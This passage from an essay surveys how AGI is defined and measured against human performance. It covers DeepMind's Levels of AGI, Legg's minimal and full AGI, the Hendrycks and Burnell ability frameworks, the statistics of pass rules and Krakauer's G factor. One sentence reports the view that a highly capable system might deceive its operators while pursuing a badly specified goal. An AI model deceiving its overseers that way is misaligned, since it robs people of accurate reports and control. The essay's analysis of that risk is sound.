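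This refutes the idea that AI will progress from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, then stay at human level for a while before surpassing it. It is compatible with a human threshold because most definitions set a minimum. Google's definition uses the phrase "at least as capable", Chalmers's AI is "at least as intelligent as an average human", and a system with the scores in the last column meets both definitions. A system reaches the threshold when its last important weakness disappears, no matter how far its strengths exceed human performance.

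People who treat human performance as a minimum often overlook two consequences. Passing the threshold could bring much more change than "human-level" suggests, because the system may already have gone from Chalmers's AI (human level) to AI+ (above human level) in most abilities. A system could also do a great deal of good or harm before it passes. A machine that is superhuman at breaking into computers is dangerous whether or not it can learn a new job, so a threshold set by a system's weakest ability gives poor warning of dangers that come from its strongest.

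The argument depends on which weaknesses matter. Musser notes that today's language models can call on other programs to make up for their weaknesses. A calculator, for example, easily fixes poor arithmetic. A weakness that a tool can easily fix shouldn't keep a system from counting as AGI. The inability to learn on the job is a better reason to withhold the label, since it affects nearly everything else.

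### Whether one threshold is worth having

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the field should stop organising itself around AGI. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which a shared term hides researchers' different goals. Another is the goal lottery, in which incentives or luck lead people to adopt goals without good scientific, engineering or social reasons. They give OpenAI's emphasis on economic value as an example.

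The trap most relevant to a threshold is "generality debt", which means relying on a tool's supposed flexibility to postpone decisions that someone will still have to make. Engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, but a system advertised as able to do anything has none, so it is hard to say what a proper test would be. Vague talk of generality also lets people avoid asking which kinds of generality are worth having.

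Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers name specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and let more communities and disciplines help choose them. They admit they can't rule out that AGI needs only a better definition, and they credit the Google DeepMind scale with avoiding some of the traps. But they argue that people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also argue that the term now carries so much cultural weight that even a careful definition will feed the hype.

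I find this convincing as advice about what researchers should aim for, but much less convincing as a reason to give up the concept. A doctor can use the word "healthy" without thinking that medicine has only one goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues offer a unifying goal to anyone who insists on one, supporting and benefiting human beings, but it is also much vaguer than AGI.

Toner accepts that a vague word can be useful, and compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud of related ideas. When every real system was narrow and far from any of these ideas, the term told listeners roughly what the speaker meant. Now some systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others, so the same word can mean an existing chatbot with tools to one person and a machine able to run civilisation to another. In an earlier post, Toner preferred "human-level AI" because it is obviously vague, while "AGI" sounds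 like a technical term. By 2026 she thought it was time to move on from "AGI".

She suggests saying which specific change one expects, and why. Her list includes fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion; AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause massive and permanent job losses; AI that no longer needs people to supply energy and chips; and AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration.

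This is better for planning than a single threshold, because an uneven profile makes it likely that these things will happen years apart. Three of the four still use humans as the bar, and the exception is consciousness, which has no human performance to match. Fully automated AI research means that machines do the research without the people who do it now, and "as adaptable as humans" uses people as the standard outright. Self-sufficient AI would have to replace the miners, builders and engineers who keep the power stations running.

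## Which humans the threshold refers to, and how many abilities must reach it

Anyone who sets a threshold at human performance has to specify which people the machine is compared with, and whether it must match them at everything, at most things or on average. Changing either choice can move the same machine from a clear pass to a clear failure.

### From an unskilled person to all of humanity

The lowest standard is the performance of someone with no training in the task. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) calls a general system "emerging" if it equals or slightly beats an unskilled human. The next standard is the average adult, which Chalmers uses for what he calls "AI". Burnell and colleagues set a slightly higher standard by excluding adults without an upper secondary education.

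Requiring a system to match skilled adults raises the threshold much more. Above the "emerging" level, Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so the comparison group for a test of English writing would include only people who are literate and fluent in English. Some definitions based on paid work are stricter still and set the threshold at the 90th percentile of professionals.

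A higher threshold than the skilled adult is the best person in each field. Shane Legg uses "full AGI" for a system that can do everything human cognition can, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. No individual has done all of that, so the system is compared with many exceptional people combined.

The highest standard is humanity combined. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, which argues against building superintelligence, gives a "bare baseline" for imagining superintelligence: a large number of AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating extremely well. Only large institutions or humanity as a whole could sensibly be matched against such a system.

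To see how much the group matters, suppose an examiner plants 20 errors in a company's accounts and a system finds 11 of them. The human scores below are invented.

| Comparison group | Definition that uses it | Errors the group finds | Does a score of 11 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with no training | "Emerging" (Morris and colleagues) | 2 | Yes |
| Average adult | Chalmers's "AI" | 4 | Yes |
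| Median adult with an upper secondary education | Burnell and colleagues' baseline | 5 | Yes |
| Median accountant | "Competent" (Morris and colleagues) | 12 | No |
| Best auditor | Legg's full AGI | 18 | No |
| All auditors working together | Aguirre's baseline for superintelligence | 20 | No |

The system is more than twice as good as an ordinary adult and still not quite as good as an ordinary accountant.

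The gap between ordinary and skilled adults is widest for specialised skills. Almost everyone can recognise a friend's face, so for that task the two groups are nearly the same people. But most adults know no Finnish, so a system that knew twenty words of it would beat the median adult. Comparing the system only with people who speak Finnish solves this problem, but a machine that matched skilled adults at most tasks would already have a wider range of abilities than any person has ever had. Nobody is as good as the median accountant at accounts, the median radiologist at X-rays and the median translator at Finnish.

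### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine definitions of AGI or something close to it, including Searle's strong AI, Gubrud's definition and OpenAI's charter. They concluded that a good definition should follow six principles:

1. It should look at what a system can do, not how it does it, so the system need not think like a person or be conscious.
2. It should consider both generality and performance.
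3. It should require cognitive and metacognitive tasks but not physical ones.
4. It should ask what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work.
5. It should use realistic tasks that people value, even if they are harder to score than standard tests.
6. It should mark out stages on the way to AGI instead of a single finishing line.

The fourth principle rules out economic tests such as a profit target.

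The third principle is the most debatable. Morris and colleagues say that physical skills make a system more general but are not a prerequisite for AGI. They note that most definitions concern non-physical tasks and that robots lagged behind software, but they accept that a system might need a body to acquire some cognitive skills. They consider metacognitive skills essential because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use. They put the most emphasis on learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help.

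The scale is based on the second principle. It has a row for each level of performance, meaning skill measured against people, and one column each for narrow and general systems. The examples in the table come from the paper, and the ratings date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None by the machine itself | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
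| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

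Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" in the first version, and some later writers still use that name. Level 5 is hard to test because no sample of people is sure to include the best performer. Burnell and colleagues chose the 99th percentile as their own top mark partly because it is hard to estimate the uncertainty in a measured maximum.

A general system's level depends on its minimum performance over most cognitive tasks, so the system can perform well above that level on some tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated them Emerging AGI overall. They wanted developers to publish each model's full mix of levels, because the single rating doesn't show it.

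Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, did not propose a benchmark for their scale, so every rating on it is a judgment. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, puts systems of around 2024 at Emerging in its summary of the scale. For 2026 the best evidence is indirect. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI (Level 2) is the level closest to Legg's definition of AGI and several others. Legg said in September 2026 that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. If his definition matches Level 2, he believed that no system had reached it.

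If he is right, Emerging now covers a very wide range. It includes a 2023 chatbot that made elementary arithmetic mistakes, and it would include a system that beat nearly every professional at programming and mathematics but remained below the median skilled adult at too many other things. A scale meant to track progress should distinguish the two. Part of the problem is that the scale has only two columns for generality, and a system that is good at a third of all cognitive tasks fits neither well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale for AI agents gives generality several levels, one of which is operating successfully across most human cognitive domains.

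### Minimal AGI, full AGI and superintelligence

Legg uses a simpler scale when he speaks for himself. In the podcast episode Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least every kind of cognitive task that a person can typically do. He had defined AGI in almost the same words in an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

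He put the bar there because a lower one would extend the label to systems that fail at things we expect of people, while a much higher one would exclude many people, even though we believe that people have general intelligence.

Full AGI is the next stage. Legg separates it from the previous stage because reaching that one does not show how to reach full AGI. A system could do everything that a typical person can and still lack whatever Mozart or Einstein had. Superintelligence comes last. Legg said he had tried several times to define it precisely and had found a significant problem each time.

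The word "typically" matters a great deal in the definition of minimal AGI. Legg seems to mean what nearly everyone can do, which is a lower standard than what the median adult can do, because he complains of systems that fail at things we'd expect of almost anybody. In December 2025 his examples were:

- learning new skills over a long period, as someone does in a new job;
- judging which of two cars in a picture is bigger when one is farther away;
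- counting the lines that meet at one point in a diagram.

Legg's test has two phases. The first is a collection of perhaps thousands of tasks on which researchers know how people typically perform, and a system that fails any one of them is not AGI. If it passes them all, a team of people gets a month or two to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. The team may look inside the system and try whatever it likes. If the team finds no such task, Legg would for most practical purposes call the system AGI.

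Developers can train for a benchmark's known list of tasks. The second phase is a good answer to this familiar weakness because the examiners choose the tasks after the system is finished. The result still depends on how inventive the examiners are and how long they have, and two teams could disagree about whether people can typically do a particular task.

In December 2025 Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%, with full AGI three to six years later, according to The Decoder's summary of the podcast, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with the 50%. By late November 2026 he had raised it to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. That article refers only to AGI, but the new figure is presumably for minimal AGI, as the old one was.

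The article links the change to a series of scientific results that researchers obtained with AI that month, including a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. It adds that independent experts had not yet checked many of the results. If they hold up, they are hard to place on Legg's scale. Proving a great theorem belongs on the list for full AGI, but Legg said in 2025 that even minimal AGI had not arrived, because AI still failed at tasks like counting lines in a diagram. Full AGI includes minimal AGI by definition, so it can't come first, but some of the abilities it requires can, and probably have.

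Definitions also vary somewhat within Google DeepMind. CNA reports that the company defines AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which sounds closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI. Someone who hears that DeepMind expects AGI by a certain date therefore needs to know which of the two the spokesperson means.

### A higher bar for work on risk

Researchers who plan for the dangers of AI often have a more capable machine in mind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. The plan covers Exceptional AGI, which matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later work.

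The plan reaches that far because they see nothing in current methods that would hold AI at the human level, so a plan for AI that only matched a typical person would soon be out of date. It stops there because they assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly without a large increase in computing power or research effort. That lets them test their methods on each generation of systems and put off planning for much more powerful ones.

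The 99th percentile is therefore a planning horizon, and danger could start well below it. For deliberate misuse, Shah and colleagues propose testing systems for particular dangerous capabilities and setting a threshold for each, which a system could cross while still Emerging overall.

Morris and colleagues link risks more directly to levels. Below Expert level, they expect harm to come mainly from how people use the systems. At Expert level, they expect large-scale job losses. They associate the most extreme risks with Exceptional AGI and superintelligence, because a system that outperforms its operators at a wide range of tasks might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. They acknowledge that the order in which abilities arrive also matters, and that a system that learned a lot of chemical engineering before it could reason well about ethics might be dangerous. This weakens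 the link between risk and overall level, since it applies at any level.

Aguirre, who also writes about risk, reserves the term "full AGI" for systems that autonomously perform roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. This is a higher bar than Legg's minimal AGI, and it differs from what Legg means by "full AGI". Aguirre considers systems that do most tasks at expert level, but with limited autonomy, only partly AGI.

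At the end of November 2026, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for industry-wide limits on superintelligence that are set relative to human abilities and can change over time. Developers would also have to show that suitable safeguards were in place before their systems crossed the next threshold. *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports their warning that something far beyond our understanding might also be beyond our control, even if it were perfectly aligned with human goals. Such a limit, like a definition of AGI, needs a human comparison group. A system capped at the level of the best person in each field would be far more capable than one capped at the level of an average adult.

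### All abilities, most abilities or an average

A definition also needs a rule for combining results on different abilities. Legg's test requires success on every task. Morris and colleagues require success on most tasks. They expect this to mean a very high percentage of a future benchmark but probably not 100%, since people don't perform consistently across all tasks either. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is a weighted average over environments, so good results in some can offset bad results in others.

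Which of two systems counts as closer to AGI can depend on the rule used. For example, System A might be at the 99th percentile of adults in eight abilities but only the 30th in metacognition and the 20th in learning, while System B is at the 55th percentile in all ten.

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median in all ten | Fails | Passes |
| Above the median in at least nine | Fails | Passes |
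| Above the median in at least six | Passes | Passes |
| Average percentile above 50 | Passes, with 84 | Passes, with 55 |

An average makes A look far better than B, although A would struggle to learn a new job and might not notice. This makes averages risky, especially when the scores have no upper limit. A system that recalls facts 40 times as well as a person, but programs only 0.7 times as well and learns a new job 0.2 times as well, has an average of more than 13 times the human level.

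Counting abilities avoids that problem, but the count depends on how the author divides them. If one list has a single entry for language and another has separate entries for reading, writing, translation and summarising, a system that is good with words will pass more entries on the second list. Requiring the system to pass every entry is much less sensitive to the division, since splitting an ability it has already mastered doesn't change the result. The drawback is that one failure disqualifies the system, even when the ability is unimportant or poorly tested.

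### How many people would pass

Applying these rules to people shows how strict they are. Suppose a test measures ten abilities, and a person passes by scoring above the median in all ten. Half of all people are above the median in any one ability. If the ten were independent, so that being good at one told us nothing about the others, the share of people who passed would be

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

In fact, people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Assume that each ability follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) and that every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 a perfect one. Each ability can then be written as the sum of two equally variable parts:

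Xᵢ = G + Sᵢ

A person's score in ability i is G + Sᵢ, where G is shared by all ten abilities and Sᵢ is specific to that one. If the median is set at zero, the person is above it in ability i whenever Sᵢ is greater than −G. The bell curve is symmetrical, so −G has the same distribution as each Sᵢ. The person is above the median in all ten only if −G is the smallest of eleven independent draws from the same curve. Each draw is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

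By the same reasoning, every number of above-median abilities from zero to ten is equally likely, which gives most of the results in the right-hand column.

| Rule | Share who pass if abilities are independent | Share who pass if every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median in all ten | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 (9%) |
| Above the median in at least nine | About 1% | 2 in 11 (18%) |
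| Above the median in at least six | 38% | 5 in 11 (45%) |
| Average of the ten above the median person's average | 50% | 50% |
| At or above the 99th percentile in all ten | 1 in 100 billion billion | About 1 in 100,000 |

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and a different value would change the numbers. But unless the abilities are almost perfectly correlated, a large majority of people will be below the median in at least one of them.

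In describing their profiles, Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median in all ten of their faculties can match at least half of their human sample. That is true of each faculty separately. But under the assumptions above, if the system is only just above each median, only 1 person in 11 would be below it in all ten faculties, and the other ten would beat it in at least one. Burnell and colleagues also say that a system below the median in one or more faculties shows "significant cognitive weaknesses". By that standard, and under the same assumptions, 10 people in 11 have such weaknesses.

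Requiring a machine to be above the median in every ability is too strict a test for general intelligence. It would exclude a machine for being below the median in some abilities, which is normal in people. Nobody thinks that a person with a below-average memory lacks general intelligence.

The strict rule is easier to defend when the purpose is to tell whether machines could replace people in general. People cover for one another's weaknesses, as when a forgetful manager relies on an assistant with a good memory. Copies of one AI system all have the same weaknesses, so a company staffed entirely by those copies would have nobody to fill the gaps. For this purpose the median may even be too low a threshold, because employers choose people for their strengths. The accountants a machine would have to replace, for example, are better with numbers than the median adult.

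For general intelligence, a lower minimum on every ability makes more sense. If each ability had to be above the 5th percentile of adults, about three in four people would pass on all ten, under the same assumption about correlation. A system that couldn't learn a new job would still fail, but a slightly forgetful one would not. Burnell and colleagues argue that a system with a significant weakness in any faculty would probably be unable to do some things that most people can do. That is a good argument for a minimum on every ability, but it doesn't particularly support setting it at the median.

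Legg's test is already closer to this, because it asks only for what people can typically do, but the same arithmetic applies when there are thousands of tasks. If 99% of people could do each of 1,000 tasks, and failures were independent, only about 1 person in 23,000 would complete them all. Real failures would cluster in the same people, so the true share would be higher, but many ordinary adults would probably still fail at something. Legg kept the bar low to avoid excluding many people, which is also a reason not to fail a system for a single mistake. An examiner could allow several attempts at each task and count only repeated failures. A person's slips of attention would then rarely matter, and the test would still detect real inabilities in people and machines.

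## Scoring AI on the range of human cognitive abilities

Applying Legg's test requires a list of the things people can typically do, and psychologists have worked on such lists for more than a century. Two groups of researchers have used this work to design ways of scoring AI systems. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, give each system a total score out of 100%. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing each system with a sample of people on each of ten faculties, without combining the results into a total.

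The psychological work goes back to 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He suggested that a single underlying quantity, which he called g for general intelligence, explained the pattern. His approach grew into factor analysis, which uses the correlations between many tests to infer a few quantities, or factors, that could have produced them. If people's scores for vocabulary and general knowledge correlate more closely with each other than with their speed at copying symbols, an analyst will treat vocabulary and knowledge as signs of one ability and copying speed as a sign of another.

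The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model arranges these factors in a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities such as acquired knowledge and reasoning about new problems below it, and many narrow abilities such as memory span at the bottom. In people, g typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in test scores. Krakauer notes that psychologists still disagree about what g is. Some think it is a real mental capacity, while others think it is only a summary that would appear anyway if different tests drew on some of the same mental processes.

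### Ten components worth ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" are at least those of a well-educated adult. They took their ten components from the broad abilities in the CHC model, which one of them, the psychologist Kevin McGrew, helped develop. They count only abilities that well-educated individuals often have, not the combined knowledge of all such people, and they leave out physical skills and specialised professional know-how.

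Hendrycks and colleagues weighted all ten components equally, at 10 points each. Reasoning about new problems might deserve more weight because it strongly predicts people's results on other tests, but they doubt that the same has to hold for AI systems. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Component | Examples of what it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
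| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out the rule behind an unfamiliar pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding a list, image or sound in mind and changing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering a story days later | 0 | 0 |
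| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Seeing what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting and comparing quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks but leave the exact questions open, so an examiner can use the best tests available at the time. They treat scores on existing benchmarks as evidence and set pass marks for many of them. A system that gets more than 95% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, earns both points for arithmetic, but only if it hasn't memorised the answers. Developers sometimes train on questions very similar to the test, so an examiner should reword the questions and see whether the system still does well. Because examiners choose their own tests,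 two of them can give the same system different scores, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

Some of the tests come from psychology. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by an unstated rule, learns only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes without warning. A system earns the point for adaptation if it makes fewer than 15 errors. To test long-term storage, an examiner might show the system a new 3,000-word story, give it the equivalent of 48 hours of other experience, and then ask about the plot in a new session without outside tools.

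GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing contributed 17 of those points, and vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored nothing, another 10. GPT-5 gained no points for storing new memories or retrieving old ones. Both models produce ideas quickly but often make up facts. A system gets the four points for accuracy only if, without searching the web, it makes up answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

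A zero doesn't always mean that a system lacks the ability, because some parts of the test give points only above a pass mark. To earn the two points for visual reasoning, a system needs more than 80% on each of five benchmarks. One that got 79% on reading clock faces and 95% on the other four would get zero, the same as a system that couldn't see at all.

### Why only 100% counts

A high total can hide a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for long-term memory storage. It would have a form of amnesia, so its users would have to explain their work again in every session. A system with nine out of ten points in every component would also score 90%, but it could probably do a job that takes months to learn. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part, and they recommend publishing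 the full profile along with the total.

*A Definition of AGI* reserves the name AGI for a score of 100% because its definition requires the versatility of a well-educated adult. Exceptional mathematical ability does not make up for being unable to remember the previous day. Although the total score looks like an average, a system must therefore meet the standard in every ability to qualify.

Developers can hide such gaps for a while. A model with a very long context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) can reread a whole project each time, so it seems to remember it. Hendrycks and colleagues say this is expensive and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. Similarly, a model that searches the web can avoid many made-up facts, though it can't reliably recall what it learned in training. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that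 people who mistake them for real abilities will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

However, 100% is a much higher standard than "a well-educated adult" suggests. Part of the reasoning score comes from Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles that involve completing a pattern of shapes, and a system gets full marks on them only at or above the 90th percentile of people. A total of 100% also requires multivariable calculus and the ability to generate a short video, which people can't do unaided. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents someone highly proficient at everything they test, rather than someone with a college degree. They report no total for any person, so their paper doesn't show whether a typical graduate would score 95% or 70%. A machine that exactly matched that graduate would get the same score and would not be AGI under their rule.

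The 57% score is for a 2025 model, and newer models very likely score higher. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the website for their definition in August 2026. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, would do better in a good harness, especially on memory, but strongly doubted it would reach 100%.

Some of the missing 43 points may also be harder to gain than others. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, a follow-up to the definition, sorts the gaps by the size of the advance each one needs. Some may need only ordinary engineering, others a breakthrough like the first reasoning models of 2024, and the hardest a change as large as the arrival of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A system's score could therefore rise a long way towards 100% before the hardest gaps were closed.

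### Percentiles in place of a total

Burnell and colleagues think that earlier efforts, including Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, cover too little of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Eight of the ten faculties Burnell's team lists are basic building blocks, such as attention and memory. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to combine several of the basic ones.

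Their procedure has three steps. Examiners test the system on many tasks for each faculty, have a large sample of people do the same tasks, and calculate the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and some should be easy for people but hard for machines. The format should also vary, because a quirk of one format, such as multiple choice, can raise or lower scores for reasons unrelated to the faculty. An independent body should audit the tasks and the results.

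Burnell and colleagues present the human median in all ten faculties as one of three example profiles, not as the threshold for AGI. They say only that a system with this profile would be likely to perform well in many real-world contexts. Even for a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty, they want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions. Because they treat a lag in any one faculty as disqualifying, an examiner could use the framework to reject a claim that a system is AGI, but would need to add a threshold to confirm one.

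The paper, published in March 2026, profiles only invented systems, because Burnell and colleagues didn't think existing benchmarks were good enough to score real ones. They found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the better benchmarks were public, so models might have trained on them. They were working with academic researchers on private replacements.

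They also want every score to include an estimate of its uncertainty. For example, a test of reasoning may partly measure reading, and a system can produce very different results when it repeats a long task.

### Collecting a human baseline

The meaning of a percentile depends on who took the test. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, the comparison changes from one component to the next. For science, a system is compared with students who chose to take American Advanced Placement exams, and the required top mark often means the 80th percentile or better among them. For Raven's matrices it is compared with the population, and for the fluency tests with a typical well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues would use the same sample of adults for everything, which would make the ten results easier to compare.

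The sample also has to be large. Suppose a system's true position is the 55th percentile in all ten faculties, and 200 people take the tests. In any one faculty, there is about an 8% chance that the sample happens to contain so many strong performers that the system scores below its median. If those errors were independent across faculties, the system would fall below the median in at least one of them more than half the time. With 2,000 people this would almost never happen. Placing a system near the top of the scale is harder still, because only about two people in a sample of 200 are above the 99th percentile.

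Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to be tested under the same conditions, with the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. Tools are the hardest of these to settle. Krakauer thinks both people and machines should have their usual tools, and says that testing a modern AI system without them is like measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write anything down. Hendrycks and colleagues switch tools off for many tests to find out whether the system itself has the ability.

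The two approaches could give opposite results for the same system. Suppose a harness saves notes from each session and loads them at the start of the next. Burnell and colleagues test the system as a whole, so the notes would count as part of its memory if the human participants could keep notes too. Hendrycks and colleagues say that looking things up in a store of documents is no substitute for an integrated memory that learns from experience, so an examiner who agreed with them might give the system a zero for storage. Since Todd expects a harness to help most with memory, the choice of approach could decide how much of the gap in GPT-5's profile counts as closed.

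A commenter on Todd's essay doubted that human ability could serve as a standard, because it varies by orders of magnitude with the tools and time people have. This is a good reason to publish the tools and time allowed alongside the score, but it doesn't make the comparison arbitrary. An employer wondering whether a machine can replace an accountant already knows what software accountants use and roughly how long they take.

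Burnell and colleagues' list of conditions to keep equal omits time and pay, both of which can change a baseline a lot. People paid a flat fee for an hour of dull puzzles have little reason to check their answers, while a machine doesn't get bored. If participants rush, the machine may beat the median without matching what they could do if they cared about the result. A bonus for correct answers would help.

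Giving people and AI systems the same time limit may not be fair. Hendrycks and colleagues allow 60 seconds for listing uses of a pencil, which favors a program that writes far faster than anyone can speak. Burnell and colleagues propose measuring response speed for every faculty but don't count it as one of the ten, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections.

### Whether machines divide into the same parts

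Both frameworks divide a machine's abilities into categories that psychologists found in people. These categories may not suit a machine, partly because factor analysis identifies abilities from differences between people. If every healthy adult could do something equally well, the analysis would find no factor for it, even if the ability were essential. Lacking that ability would then not lower a machine's score. This may be one reason why Todd, who expects some missing abilities to be hard to test, guesses that 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale would not be enough for AGI.

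Burnell and colleagues are less exposed to this problem because they also drew on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, which can reveal abilities that hardly vary among healthy people. Their list therefore includes attention and metacognition, which Hendrycks and colleagues do not list separately. It has no separate entry for mathematics or speed. They also do not divide memory into long-term and short-term, because these are mechanisms of the human brain that may not apply to AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues base three of their ten components on that division. Researchers have probably not settled what the parts of cognition are, even for people, since two groups starting from the same science disagree this much.

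GPT-5's results suggest that its abilities divide partly by type of input. CHC researchers treat working memory in people as one broad ability, although it covers words, sounds and images. GPT-5 earned full marks for working memory with text but only 2 points out of 8 for the other kinds. On the speed tests, it earned every point for reading, writing and arithmetic and none on the other seven tests, several of which involve images or sound. Of the 43 points it missed overall, 16 were for seeing, hearing, or working memory for images and sounds. Its poor handling of anything other than text therefore lowered its score in several supposedly separate components.

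Krakauer treated 39 language models released between February 2019 and December 2025 as if they were people taking an intelligence test, with 14 benchmarks as the questions. He then used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, to find the single weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation across the models. He calls this combination G, the machine counterpart of g.

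G, the general factor in AI models' benchmark scores, appears much stronger than g, its human equivalent. Part of the difference arises because newer models do better at nearly everything, which makes any two benchmarks look related. Krakauer found that all 28 correlations between pairs of eight benchmarks were positive, with an average of 0.82. For the 19 models with results on all five of his main benchmarks, G accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the 40% to 60% typical of people. When he removed the improvement over time, G's share fell to 77%.

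Krakauer also compared models released close together. G accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, when companies were mostly training larger models on more data, and 77% among those released from April to September 2024. He attributes the drop to companies choosing different designs and specialities, such as writing code. Each group contained only seven models, and he describes his conclusions as provisional. A stricter test confirmed a general factor in both periods but could not confirm a second factor in either.

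Krakauer concludes that AI is heading toward a greater variety of abilities rather than toward AGI. His numbers don't show this, because G describes a group of models, whereas AGI is about what one system can do. While G's share was falling, the models' average score rose from 59% to 80%. Every system in a group could match people at everything, and the group would still show no G if the systems' remaining strengths and weaknesses were unrelated.

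Krakauer's evidence that models trade one skill for another is also weaker than it looks. After subtracting G, he found that 7 of the 10 correlations between the five benchmarks were negative, and he took this to mean that improving one skill weakens another. But G is almost a plain average of the five scores, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its own average on some benchmarks must be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone pushes the average correlation to about −0.25, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found.

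The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with writing code (0.53), which suggests that models have something like broad abilities below G. However, all five benchmarks consist of written questions on knowledge, mathematics, science and code. They don't test vision, hearing or memory across sessions, so they can't show whether the CHC model's parts fit machines. A better test would give many models the full range of Hendrycks and colleagues' tasks and see which scores rise and fall together.

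If abilities correlate less closely in newer models, as the weakening of G suggests, a high score in mathematics is weaker evidence about a model's other abilities. That is a good reason to test each ability separately, as both frameworks do.

How the abilities are divided into categories matters less for deciding whether a system has matched people than for measuring how close it is. If people can hold a tune in mind and a system can't, the system falls short whether the examiner records the failure under memory or hearing. But a partial score like GPT-5's 57% depends on the categories. Grouping the same tasks by type of input, with separate categories for text, images, sound and anything that must be remembered between sessions, would give the same model a different score.

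## Human level defined by economically valuable work

Hendrycks, Burnell and their colleagues test abilities that people use in their jobs. Other definitions, such as Gubrud's from 1997, are based on whether a machine can do the work rather than on its abilities. The best known, in OpenAI's 2018 charter, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a given machine qualifies can depend on how one interprets almost any word of that phrase.

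### The charter's wording

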